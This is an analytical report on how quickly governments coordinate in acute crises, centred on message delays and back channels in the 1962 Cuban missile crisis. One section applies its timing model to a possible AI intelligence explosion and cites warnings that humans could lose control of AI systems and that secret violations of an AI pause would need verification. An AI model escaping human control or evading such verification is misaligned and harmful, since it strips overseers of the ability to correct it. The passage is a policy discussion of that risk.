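# How quickly states coordinate in an acute crisis

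## What coordination between states involves and how its speed is measured

A war scare, a bank run or a new disease can worsen within days. Ordinary diplomacy, with its instructions, drafts, legal reviews and ratifications, takes months or years. Whether governments that need each other's help can agree in time depends on how long joint action takes and how much time the crisis allows.

An acute crisis here means a threat that worsens within hours to months, so that a late agreement is worth much less than an early one. Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, define a foreign policy crisis as a situation in which a state's highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. Lipscy (2020), in *COVID-19 and the Politics of Crisis*, drops the military condition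 and defines a crisis by threat, uncertainty and time pressure, so the term also covers pandemics and financial panics. This wider definition suits a study of speed better because some of the fastest joint action on record was not military.

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each party already helps the others by pursuing its own interest. Cooperation is needed when interests do not align on their own and the parties have to adjust their actions through negotiation. By this standard, two governments that close their borders on the same day, each for its own reasons, have not coordinated.

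### Statements, agreements and action

A negotiation can produce a joint statement, a binding agreement, or action that has taken effect, and news reports often do not distinguish between them.

A joint statement is a political promise that international law does not govern, so a government that breaks it incurs no legal responsibility. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, collected more than three thousand nonbinding agreements made by the United States and found that successive administrations have relied on them more and more. One reason is that they are faster to make and face fewer domestic constraints. A treaty under Article II of the US Constitution needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, while the executive branch maintains that it can make a nonbinding agreement on practically any topic without asking Congress.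 Bradley and colleagues add that such agreements often work much like binding ones, since international law also relies on reciprocity and reputation for enforcement. That argument should be weakest when a single broken promise decides the outcome, because reciprocity depends on states dealing with each other again.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. It distinguishes a "contracting state", which has consented to be bound by a treaty, from a "party", for which the treaty is also in force. The gap between consent and entry into force can be long. The Convention itself opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. Most of the delay arises within states, after diplomats have finished negotiating. *Treaty legalization, security interests,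 and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties* (Onderco and Vignoli, 2025) examines what determined the length of ratification delays between 1976 and 2020, on the premise that these delays deeply affect cooperation on disarmament. States can also make binding agreements quickly. The Convention allows a state to bind itself by signature alone, allows states to apply a treaty provisionally before it is in force, and lets a head of state, head of government or foreign minister conclude a treaty without producing written authority.

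Action is in effect once the ships have turned round, the money is available or the machines are off. This can happen long after states reach an agreement, and sometimes before the agreement has legal force. Negotiators concluded two copyright treaties in December 1996, but the treaties entered into force only in 2002, according to KEI, a group that works on intellectual property. The US Congress passed its own copyright law for the internet in October 1998, more than three years before the treaties entered into force.

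### The stages and the timing condition

Joint action passes through six stages. Detection ends when governments know of the threat. First contact is the first message about it from one government to another. The third stage is a proposal definite enough to accept or refuse, and the fourth is bargaining, which lasts until the sides agree. Implementation lasts from the agreement until the promised action is in effect. In verification, each party checks that the others are keeping the agreement, and a distrustful government may want these checks in place before it acts. Coordination time runs from when governments know of the crisis to when they agree, and implementation time covers the rest.

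Governments act in time if

*detection + first contact + proposal + agreement + implementation < the time the crisis leaves*

with the time needed to set up verification added on the left wherever a party refuses to move without it. The sum assumes that each stage waits for the one before. Governments can shorten it by overlapping them, as when a ministry prepares an order while diplomats are still arguing over its terms, or by doing some of the work before any crisis begins.

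A quick agreement is not enough if states lack the time to carry it out. In an invented example, two countries share a river, and a dam near their border will burst 30 days after it first cracks. The governments might agree almost at once to lower the reservoir, but the downstream country would first have to empty its own reservoir. Alternatively, they might take two weeks to agree to evacuate the valley.

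| Stage | Lowering the reservoir | Evacuating the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 days | 4 days |
| First contact | 1 day | 1 day |
| Proposal | 1 day | 1 day |
| Agreement | 1 day | 12 days |
| Implementation | 28 days | 10 days |
| Total | 35 days | 28 days |

The agreement that took three days to coordinate takes effect five days after the dam bursts, while the one that took fourteen days takes effect in time, with two days to spare. Verification adds no time in either case because each side can see what the other is doing.

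The same gap occurs in economic policy. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Should Policy Be Active or Passive?* explains that economists divide the delay in fighting a recession into an inside lag, from the shock to the decision, and an outside lag, from the decision to its effect. Central bankers can put money into the banking system quickly once they know of a problem, but according to Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, demand may take a year or more to respond.

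Public health officials time each stage of an outbreak response separately. Under the 7-1-7 target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one more day, and complete seven early response actions, such as laboratory confirmation, within another seven days. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, reviewed 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials met the detection target in 54% of them, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%, but all three in only 27%. A later study of 1,435 events in Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, reports much better rates for detection (85%) and response (83%) and a similar one for notification (73%), but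 only half the events met all three targets. That is close to the product of the three rates, about 51%, which one would expect if delays at each stage were unrelated. These figures come from within single countries, where a ministry can often order the next step, whereas nobody has that authority between governments.

An agreement meant to last has a second timing problem, because a party may break it in secret. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets out the condition for two rival countries, a leader and a follower, that have both paused their AI development. Suppose the follower secretly resumes. The leader stays paused for the detection lag *D*, the time it takes to discover the violation, and then for the time *ℓ* that it needs to restart its own programme. If the agreed pause has only a time *R* left to run, the leader restarts then at the latest. It resumes with its lead intact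 only if

*min(D + ℓ, R) < T*

where *T* is the time the follower needs to catch up with the halted leader. *T* is not fixed. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a violation committed later succeeds sooner. In Gan's calibration, whose inputs are illustrative, *T* falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months a year later. Discovery after ten months would therefore be soon enough for a violation on the first day and too late for one at month 12.

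Nuclear inspectors have worked to a related rule for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates a "conversion time" for each kind of nuclear material, meaning the time a state would need to turn it into the metal components of a bomb:

- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form
- one to three weeks for their pure compounds
- one to three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel
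- three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

Inspectors should be able to detect a diversion in roughly the conversion time, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That standard looks loose compared with Gan's inequality. If detection takes all of the conversion time, other governments must respond within the time it takes to transport the material and assemble the weapon, which the IAEA does not count as part of the conversion time.

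### When the clock starts

The same negotiation can seem fast or slow depending on whether one counts from the event, from its discovery, or from the point at which all the governments concerned regard it as a crisis. For example, a US recession began in July 1990, but according to Lumen Learning, members of the committee that sets US monetary policy noticed the slowdown only in late October. Their response was prompt if counted from when they noticed, but more than three months late if counted from the start of the recession. In 2007, the Federal Reserve began to ease policy in September, before the recession began in December.

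Outbreak investigators set rules beforehand for dating an outbreak's emergence and detection. For a disease new to the area, Bochner and colleagues date emergence to the day the first linked patient develops symptoms, and detection to the day anyone first records the event in any system. Diplomatic crises have no such rule. Recognition is partly a judgement, and sometimes a formal one. The British International Studies Association notes that the World Health Organization took expert advice before declaring COVID-19 an international emergency. If timing started at recognition, a government that was slow to admit a danger would still score well for speed.

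Coordination time strictly starts when the governments learn of the event, but there may be no clear record of that moment. The following chapters therefore date each crisis by both the event and the first contact between the governments, which is usually documented in a cable, a letter or a record of a call. The governments normally learn of the event between these two dates, so counting from the event gives the longest defensible figure and counting from first contact gives the shortest.

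### Allies, rivals and common threats

How long each stage takes depends heavily on who is negotiating. Allies tend to have open lines of communication and officials who know one another, and they can often trust each other's promises. Their delays are more likely to come from arguments over cost and from domestic procedures.

During a crisis, rivals have to build much of what they need to coordinate, and verification is slow and unwelcome to them. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's explanation that arms control is rare because the openness that would prove compliance can also expose a country to attack. Rivals in a confrontation threaten each other, so information that would calm one side may weaken the other.

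Rivals may also face a danger from a third source, such as a virus, a terrorist network or a collapsing bank. Neither rival gains from the danger, which removes one obstacle to cooperation. Gan draws on work by Axelrod and Keohane to argue that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few. Trade talks fit the point about numbers. The first round of global tariff negotiations, with 23 participants, finished within eight months, while the Doha Round, with more than 150 members, had passed its tenth year with no end in sight when VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* appeared. The agenda had also grown, so the number of parties does not explain the whole difference.

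Countries facing a common threat can still gain by cheating on an agreement. In Gan's example, joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race 1.0, so both prefer joint restraint to a race. But a country that advances in secret while the other waits gets 3.2, and the one left waiting gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Rivals facing a shared danger may therefore agree quickly but still need as much verification as other rivals.

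### What a few famous cases can show

Much of the evidence on speed comes from a few episodes: the Cuban missile crisis, the weeks after September 11, the 2008 financial crisis with its emergency lending between central banks, and the COVID-19 pandemic. But HCSS's *Back to the Brink* counts over 450 international crises since the end of the First World War, 45% of them without violence. According to the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Project Info*, researchers began planning a systematic collection of such cases only in 1975, when little was known about crises outside Europe or those of weak states. Their data cover only military-security crises, not epidemics or bank runs.

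One well-documented case in which two hostile governments settled terms within a certain number of days proves that it can be done in that time, and the documents may show which stage took longest. A handful of cases cannot show how likely such a settlement is. The selection is also biased towards crises that ended well, because confrontations that governments failed to settle are remembered as the start of wars, and officials who succeeded are more likely to describe how they did it. This seriously weakens the evidence on the timing condition, because negotiations that came a week too late would be the best evidence of where the limit lies. The pandemic partly offsets the bias, as a case that went less well. The Loop's *Is global governance fit for crisis?* contrasts it with the financial crisis, in which international institutions held up well. Larger samples can also suffer from selection.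 The five countries in the outbreak study chose events by judgement from those with available data, whereas the Thai researchers included every event that met the national criteria.

### Applying the condition to AI

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that packs years of advances into months or less. AI systems do the research that improves AI, and the improved systems then do more of the research, faster. The takeoff window is the time between a credible warning of such an explosion and the point after which a slowdown would come too late. A slowdown is an agreed limit on the pace of frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems). It can range from a mild restriction on the size of new training runs to a complete stop. *Mechanisms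 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) holds that either would need verification.

An intelligence explosion would be both a crisis between the United States and China and a threat to them both. Chan and colleagues warn that one state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that humans everywhere could lose control of the AI systems. It would be hard to tell when the time available for coordination had started or when it would end. Much of the evidence that an explosion had begun would be inside private companies, where outsiders might not see it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. Governments would therefore be negotiating without knowing their deadline, which is one reason Chan and colleagues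 want the preparations made beforehand.

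## Message delays between Washington and Moscow in October 1962

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union settled a nuclear confrontation largely through letters that could take half a day to arrive. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites that the Soviet Union had been secretly building in Cuba, according to the State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*. President John F. Kennedy received the first firm information at 9 a.m. on 16 October, as he told the public six days later in his *Radio and Television Report to the American People* (1962).

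Kennedy chose to tell Moscow nothing during those six days, so faster cables would not have shortened the delay. Even the US embassy in Moscow learned of the crisis only on 21 October, according to Mullins's *Embassy Moscow*. The two governments still met in that time. On the 16th the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, assured the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, that a port the Soviets were building in Cuba was just for fishing. On the 18th Kennedy received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, without revealing what he knew, according to a caption in *Thirteen Days* (1969), his brother Robert's memoir. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, had proposed a private letter to Khrushchev on the 17th. Mullins reports that the idea was dropped when Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, judged that nobody could write such a letter without letting Khrushchev outmanoeuvre them.

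The first contact came at 6 p.m. on 22 October. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalls in *Interview with Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin* (2012) that Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave him a letter for Khrushchev and the text of a speech that Kennedy would broadcast an hour later. Dobrynin's government had not told him about the nuclear missiles. In the speech, Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" to stop weapons from reaching Cuba. Khrushchev publicly agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, and the United States lifted the quarantine on 20 November. Coordination took twelve days from Kennedy's first briefing to Khrushchev's agreement, or a little under six days from the first contact.

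### The letter of 26 October, hour by hour

On 26 October Khrushchev sent a long private letter outlining a settlement. If the United States promised not to invade Cuba, he wrote, the need for Soviet military specialists there would disappear. The times below come from *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath*, volume XI of the State Department's documentary series *Foreign Relations of the United States*, and from *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), a copy of the volume VI text. Washington was seven hours behind Moscow.

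| Moscow | Washington | Event | Time since delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:43 p.m. | 9:43 a.m. | A messenger delivers the letter to the US embassy | 0 h 00 min |
| 7:00 p.m. | 12 noon | Time on the embassy's telegram 1101 | 2 h 17 min |
| 1:00 a.m. | 6:00 p.m. | The first section reaches the State Department | 8 h 17 min |
| 4:00 a.m. | 9:00 p.m. | The last section arrives | 11 h 17 min |
| 4:15 a.m. | 9:15 p.m. | The State Department passes the text to the White House | 11 h 32 min |

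Translation took roughly the first two hours, if the embassy had finished it by the time on the telegram. The longest gap was the six hours before the first section arrived, when staff had to encrypt, send and decrypt the text. The published documents do not show how long each of those steps took. The remaining sections took another three hours, and the final relay across Washington took fifteen minutes.

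Most of this delay was specific to the Moscow link. A telegram from the US mission in New York dated 2 p.m. on 27 October reached the State Department at 2:06 p.m., although one from the previous evening had taken 79 minutes. Kennedy had no secure telephone line to Khrushchev, but he could telephone his allies. He spoke to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, on the 26th and to NATO's commander in Paris, on a secure line, on the 27th.

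Popular accounts differ slightly on the length of the delay. 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline* puts it at nearly 12 hours, while Maranzani (2013), in *In Case of Emergency*, puts it at more than 12. The documents support the lower figure. They also contradict the State Department's online history, where the message's evening arrival is taken to mean that Khrushchev sent it in the middle of the Moscow night. The embassy had the message before five in the afternoon.

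The hurried translation also caused problems. Volume XI notes a garble in the text, and the two published versions of telegram 1101 word Khrushchev's central offer differently. In one, he proposes to declare that Soviet ships bound for Cuba "are not carrying any armaments", which is a claim about their present cargo. In the other, they "will not carry any kind of armaments", which is a promise about future shipments.

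According to AwesomeStories' *The Secret Deal*, the Soviet embassy in Washington had no fast and secure line to Moscow for Dobrynin's most important report of the crisis, so he had to call a bicycle messenger from the telegraph company Western Union. This popular retelling gives no times, but other evidence limits how long the report could have taken to reach Moscow. Dobrynin wrote it after meeting Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, at 7:45 p.m. on Saturday 27 October, which was 2:45 a.m. on Sunday in Moscow. In an interview hosted by George Washington University, Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troyanovsky remembered taking the report down by telephone while the Soviet leadership was meeting that Sunday morning, then reading it to them. The conversation, drafting, encryption, bicycle ride and decryption therefore took little more than nine hours at most.

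### Radio and the press as a faster channel

By the last weekend of the crisis, both leaders had stopped waiting for the cables. Moscow radio broadcast Khrushchev's next letter at 5 p.m. on 27 October, when the US embassy received the Russian text. It was 10 a.m. in Washington, where the Executive Committee, Kennedy's group of crisis advisers, was starting a meeting. Kennedy read the letter aloud to them in pieces as it came in. Broadcasting the letter avoided encryption and relay through the State Department. The Soviet news agency TASS also issued an official English version of Khrushchev's 28 October letter, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), so the Americans did not have to translate it. *Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko's Instructions to the USSR Ambassador to the USA* (1962) directed Dobrynin to tell Robert Kennedy that the answer would come by radio that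 day.

Washington also gave Kennedy's replies to the press before cabling them to Moscow. When the State Department cabled his reply of 27 October at 8:05 p.m., it had already given the text to the Soviet embassy in Washington and to the press. The next day Kennedy wrote that he was replying at once to Khrushchev's broadcast, although the official text had not yet reached him. The White House released that answer at 4:35 p.m., and the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962) bears the time 5:03 p.m., so journalists had it about half an hour before the cable left.

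Talks through the United Nations in New York were slower, because the Soviet delegate still needed instructions from Moscow. On 26 October U Thant, the UN's acting secretary-general, asked him only whether the leaders' recent letters could be published, and the delegate replied that he would have to ask.

A broadcast is fast because it is public, which makes it a poor way to bargain. Khrushchev's broadcast letter of 27 October asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy had wanted those missiles out for more than a year, but he complained in a meeting that the public demand left him no chance to talk privately to the Turks. Before the meeting ended, the Turkish government had told the press that the proposal was not conceivable. The two sides eventually settled the issue of Turkey through a private channel.

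### How many exchanges fit into six days

If a message takes *d* hours in each direction and the two governments together spend *c* hours preparing their letters, the number of full exchanges that fit into *T* hours is

*T / (2d + c)*

The time from first contact to settlement, *T*, was about 144 hours. With a message delay, *d*, of 12 hours, that would have allowed six exchanges if both governments had replied immediately, or three if each had taken 12 hours over each letter. If Washington had contacted Moscow on 16 October, there would have been time for roughly twice as many exchanges in either case.

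Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged ten letters during the crisis, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010). That makes at most five exchanges, or one every 29 hours. If every letter had taken 12 hours to arrive, the two governments would have had an implausibly short five hours between them per exchange to read, argue and write, so some letters must have arrived much faster. The first exchange is consistent with this. Rusk handed over Kennedy's letter at 6 p.m. on 22 October, and the US embassy's telegram with Khrushchev's answer, reproduced in HistoryCentral's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1962), is timed only 16 hours later. In that time Kennedy's letter had to reach Khrushchev and the reply had to be written.

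Officials in Washington nevertheless assumed that each exchange would take a day. On the afternoon of 27 October, Kennedy predicted that if his reply ignored Turkey, Khrushchev would write back to ask for it, and the United States would lose 24 hours while work on the missile sites continued. Some early American plans would have allowed too little time for even one considered reply. In a paper printed by the State Department, CIA director John McCone had proposed telling Gromyko and the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro, what the Americans knew and giving them 24 hours to begin dismantling the weapons. If Gromyko had needed to consult Moscow over a link with a 12-hour delay each way, his instructions would have arrived as the deadline expired.

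### Two letters and one reply

Moscow radio broadcast a second letter from Khrushchev less than 13 hours after his letter of 26 October reached the White House. The new letter was harsher, and Kennedy's advisers could not tell which offer stood. National security adviser McGeorge Bundy suggested that hardliners in Moscow had published their preferred demands to block Khrushchev's private offer. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon suspected a stalling tactic. Because the text arrived in pieces, the advisers were also unsure whether Khrushchev wanted missiles removed from Turkey alone or from all NATO countries.

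Troyanovsky's account contradicts Bundy's guess. Troyanovsky was in the building, though he was speaking long afterwards. He said that Khrushchev dictated both letters and aides polished them. Between the two letters, Khrushchev had taken up the idea of trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey, which the American columnist Walter Lippmann had suggested in print. Khrushchev thought a trade would look better for the Soviet Union than just an American promise not to attack. According to a CIA analysis written on the day of the second letter, the Soviet leaders had come to expect early American action against the missile sites since sending the first letter, and wanted to prevent it. Both explanations may be true.

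Kennedy answered Khrushchev's first letter, describing its terms as "generally acceptable," and mentioned the terms of the second only as something the two governments might discuss later. He could choose between the letters because he had not yet replied to either.

### Whether the delay brought war closer

27east reports that White House advisers thought faster communications could have averted the crisis, and Maranzani writes that the long delay made it worse. The first claim is hard to sustain because the Soviet Union had been building the missile sites since the summer, and after 16 October Kennedy's secrecy kept the two governments from discussing them.

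The second claim has better evidence. On 26 October the Executive Committee met at 10 a.m., seventeen minutes after Khrushchev's letter reached the US embassy in Moscow. Kennedy told the group that only an invasion or a trade would get the missiles out of Cuba. Later that day, after an unofficial hint had arrived through a journalist, he told Macmillan that a settlement based on guarantees for Cuba was still too vague to judge. By then, American officials had held Khrushchev's written version for at least six hours.

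The delay may also be why Khrushchev sent his second letter before Kennedy had answered the first. Kennedy's reply left 22 hours and 50 minutes after the White House received the first letter. If that letter had arrived instantly and he had taken just as long, his reply would have gone out at about 8:30 a.m. on 27 October, an hour and a half before the second letter was broadcast. That would probably have been too late to stop the second letter, which Khrushchev's aides had already polished. But the White House spent some of those 23 hours arguing about the second letter. Without that argument, Kennedy might have replied sooner, perhaps soon enough to stop it.

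Kennedy had time to deliberate at the start of the crisis because the discovery of the missiles was kept secret. He said in December 1962 that if he had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, he would probably not have chosen as prudently as he did. His recollection seems to support those who credit slowness with keeping the peace, but slow cables did not give him that time, because no message about the missiles was on its way to anyone. Only the sender can think about a letter while it is in transit, and Khrushchev used the day after his first letter to demand more.

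Deliberation also took far more time than transmission. The Americans took 153 hours to get from Kennedy's first briefing to first contact. All ten letters together would have spent about 115 hours in transit if each had been as slow as the one of 26 October. Even for that letter, Washington spent twice as long on its answer as the cable had taken to arrive.

Faster cables would not have removed some of the worst dangers. On 27 October Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba on the orders of an officer Troyanovsky described as medium-ranked, and another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory because of a navigational error. The letters were also not always a reliable guide to what a government was doing, and a faster cable would have misled Kennedy sooner on 24 October. Khrushchev's letter that day denounced the quarantine so fiercely that Kennedy concluded the Soviet ships would run it. According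 to Unredacted, Khrushchev had ordered them to turn back before he sent the letter.

The delay mattered most on the final night, when almost no time was left. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had recommended a major air strike on Monday 29 October unless the missiles were disarmed at once. On Saturday evening Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States needed a commitment by the next day. Cables took 12 hours each way, so a cabled answer could have arrived on Sunday evening only if Khrushchev had decided immediately. If he had taken as long as President Kennedy took to answer the letter of 26 October, his reply would have reached Washington on Monday evening. Moscow radio instead broadcast his acceptance on Sunday morning, Washington time.

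## Back channels and the terms that ended the Cuban missile crisis

Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated mostly by letter, but they settled the question of the American missiles in Turkey through a back channel, an unofficial or secret route that governments use alongside formal diplomacy. A government can disown what an unofficial messenger said, so it can test an offer without committing itself. It can also secretly make a concession that would anger its allies or voters. But the other side often cannot tell whether the messenger speaks for the government. The Americans used several back channels in 1962 and misjudged at least two of them.

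### Bolshakov's assurances

The oldest back channel ran through Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington under cover as a journalist. He began meeting Robert Kennedy in May 1961 and carried messages between the two leaders that bypassed both foreign ministries. In the autumn of 1962 he passed on assurances that the Soviet Union was sending Cuba only defensive weapons. He may well have believed them, since Moscow had not told Dobrynin about the missiles either. The Kennedys stopped trusting him once they had seen the photographs of the missiles.

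Misunderstandings could also arise when nobody lied. In late September the President received a letter from Khrushchev by a secret route. According to the introduction to *Meeting on the Soviet Union*, a transcript of a White House discussion of the letter, Soviet leaders had apparently understood Robert Kennedy to say that Washington would accept a long moratorium on nuclear tests. A casual remark can be mistaken for an offer when there is no agreed text to check it against.

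### Scali, Feklisov and an offer nobody had authorised

On 26 October the ABC News correspondent John Scali had lunch with Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's Washington station chief, whom he knew as a Soviet diplomat named Alexander Fomin. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had suggested a bargain in which the Soviet Union would dismantle its missile bases under UN supervision and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Rusk took this for the first concrete offer from the Soviet leadership, and that evening he sent Scali back to tell Feklisov that the US government saw real possibilities in it. Khrushchev's letter of the same day only implied that the Soviet Union would remove the missiles, but the President's advisers read it together with Scali's report and concluded that they had an acceptable offer.

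Moscow had made no such offer through Feklisov. Fursenko and Naftali traced his cables through the Soviet intelligence archives in *Using KGB Documents*. Feklisov had to explain to his superiors who Scali was, which would have been unnecessary if they had chosen Scali as a channel. In Feklisov's account, Scali proposed the bargain, and the lunch ended inconclusively.

The timing also rules out any influence on Khrushchev's letters. The first reached the US embassy in Moscow almost four hours before the lunch began at 1:30 p.m. Feklisov did not cable his report until about midnight, and it arrived at 2:20 p.m. Moscow time on the 27th. KGB staff took an hour to decipher and summarise it, and it then sat in the chairman's office for four more hours. By the time it went to the Foreign Ministry, at about 7:20 p.m., Khrushchev had sent his second letter. The unofficial route had taken nearly a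 day, about twice as long as the slow official cable of the 26th.

Accounts still differ on who first suggested the bargain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* says Feklisov did, on his own initiative. Feklisov credited Scali. He later denied in his memoirs that they had discussed any settlement at lunch, although his own cable shows that they had. Fursenko and Naftali think the two men revived an idea that U Thant and others had been promoting since 24 October.

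Kennedy believed that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev. The mistake did little damage because Khrushchev was moving in the same direction. On 27 October he told the Presidium, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that they should not be obstinate. According to the Soviet Communist Party Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), he thought the Soviet Union would win if it withdrew the missiles and the Americans gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan. If he had been determined to keep the missiles, Washington would have based its reply on an offer that did not exist.

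### U Thant's public mediation

U Thant worked largely in public, but he too gave the leaders cover, because a government can accept a mediator's proposal without appearing to give in to its opponent. He addressed the Security Council on 24 October, and by the next day both governments had published replies to his appeal. Khrushchev agreed to send no arms to Cuba while negotiations lasted. U Thant also urged the Americans to trade a guarantee of Cuba's territory for the removal of the missiles. According to *Unsung Mediator*, he took the idea from a speech by the Cuban president, Osvaldo Dorticós, on 8 October.

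A full negotiation in New York would have been much slower. American officials expected it to last several weeks, and before it began they wanted the Soviet Union to make the missiles inoperable within 48 hours. Rusk estimated that the UN would need at least 300 people in Cuba to verify this. Because verification had to come before bargaining, time could have run out before the talks reached the terms.

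President Kennedy also had a plan to use U Thant as cover for a trade. On 27 October he had Rusk prepare a statement for Andrew Cordier, a former UN official in New York, proposing the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba and American missiles from Turkey. On a signal from Rusk, Cordier would have given the statement to U Thant to put forward as a UN proposal. Rusk never sent the signal. The plan is good evidence that the President was considering a public trade, but he had not committed to one.

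### Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin, 27 October

Late that Saturday the President and eight advisers agreed on a private offer. Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy tell Dobrynin, in addition to what was in the President's letter, that the United States would withdraw its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. The group agreed to tell nobody else and to warn the Soviets that any mention of the promise would cancel it.

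Robert Kennedy telephoned Dobrynin at about 7:15 p.m. and met him alone at the Justice Department half an hour later. The fullest account is Dobrynin's (1962) *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*. Kennedy began with the American plane that Soviet forces had shot down that day. He said that the President was under strong pressure to let American planes return fire, and that doing so could start a chain reaction. Dobrynin objected that the planes had no right to be over Cuba, but Kennedy said there was no time for that argument.

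He then went through the terms of the President's letter. The Soviet Union would stop work on the bases and put the weapons out of use under international control. In exchange, the United States would end the quarantine and give assurances that it would not invade Cuba.

Dobrynin asked about the missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy answered that if they were the only obstacle, the President saw no insurmountable difficulty. But he said that NATO had formally approved the bases, and that a unilateral announcement of their withdrawal would tear the alliance apart. Withdrawal would take at least four to five months under NATO's procedures, he said, and the President could say nothing about it publicly. Kennedy asked for a clear answer the next day and gave Dobrynin the number of a direct telephone line to the White House.

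Kennedy's own accounts differ from Dobrynin's. He gave them in his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), which he dated 30 October, and in his memoir, *Thirteen Days*. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published the relevant passage of the memoir beside the cable.

| | Dobrynin's cable | Kennedy's memorandum | *Thirteen Days* |
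|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | No insurmountable difficulty; withdrawal in four to five months | No deal; a crossed-out sentence mentions four or five months | No deal, but the missiles would be gone soon after the crisis |
| Secrecy | The President can say nothing in public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Deadline | An answer the next day, as a request | A commitment by the next day, or "drastic consequences" | A commitment by the next day |
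| If the bases stay | The United States would bomb them in the extreme case | The United States would remove them | The United States would remove them |

Dobrynin's cable is more trustworthy than Robert Kennedy's account of what was said about the missiles in Turkey. Dobrynin dated it the day of the meeting, and the crossed-out sentence in Kennedy's memo contains the same timetable. Sorensen, who edited Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, admitted at a conference in Moscow in 1989 that Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the missiles were part of the deal, and that he had removed the passage because the trade was still secret.

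Robert Kennedy also confirmed the promise on 30 October, the date of the memorandum in which he denied it. That day he returned a private letter in which Khrushchev had put the understanding in writing. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* that Kennedy feared such a document could surface and ruin his political career. Kennedy added that the missiles in Cuba had brought suspicion "even into confidential channels of contact". He could offer only his word, but he reminded Dobrynin that the President had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. Because secrecy ruled out a written agreement, the two sides relied on their past dealings.

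The accounts of the deadline differ less than they seem to, since Kennedy also denied giving an ultimatum. In a commentary published by the National Security Archive, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein describe the message as an ultimatum in practice. They think both men called it a request so that Khrushchev could accept it more easily. It would have been harder to soften a public demand this way.

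### Whether the offer changed Khrushchev's mind

Soviet notes indicate that the Presidium decided to remove the missiles before it discussed Dobrynin's report. *Presidium Protocol 63* (Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union, 1962) places the agreement to dismantle the installations near the start of the 28 October session, with Khrushchev already dictating a letter to Kennedy, and mentions Dobrynin's message only in the continuation of the session. The notes give no times, so it is unclear from them how much of the letter had been written when the report arrived.

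Historians disagree about how much difference the report made. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) summarises an older account in which the promise on Turkey and the President's letter together made Khrushchev back down. Lebow and Stein argue that the offer gave Khrushchev a positive reason to withdraw and succeeded where threats alone might have failed. In *Unsung Mediator*, by contrast, the report reinforces a decision to retreat that Khrushchev has already announced to the Presidium. His reasons are American war preparations, the shooting down of the plane and Castro's warning that an invasion is almost inevitable.

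Khrushchev's memoirs support the older account, since he called Dobrynin's report the climax of the crisis. But his memory is a weak guide. He also remembered Robert Kennedy warning that the American military might overthrow the President, while Dobrynin's cable contains only a remark about generals who were "itching for a fight".

The order of the notes makes it unlikely that the offer caused the decision to withdraw, but it probably affected the speed and form of the answer. Moscow hurried to send Robert Kennedy advance word that the reply would be favourable, and Khrushchev kept Turkey out of his public acceptance. The United States may therefore have been able to get the settlement without promising to remove its missiles from Turkey. Nobody in Washington could have known that on Saturday evening, when Khrushchev had most recently demanded exactly this trade.

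### Six days to terms, six months to completion

The United States and the Soviet Union reached terms within six days of first contact, partly by leaving Cuba and Turkey, where the missiles were based, out of the negotiations. Cuba and Turkey then slowed the implementation.

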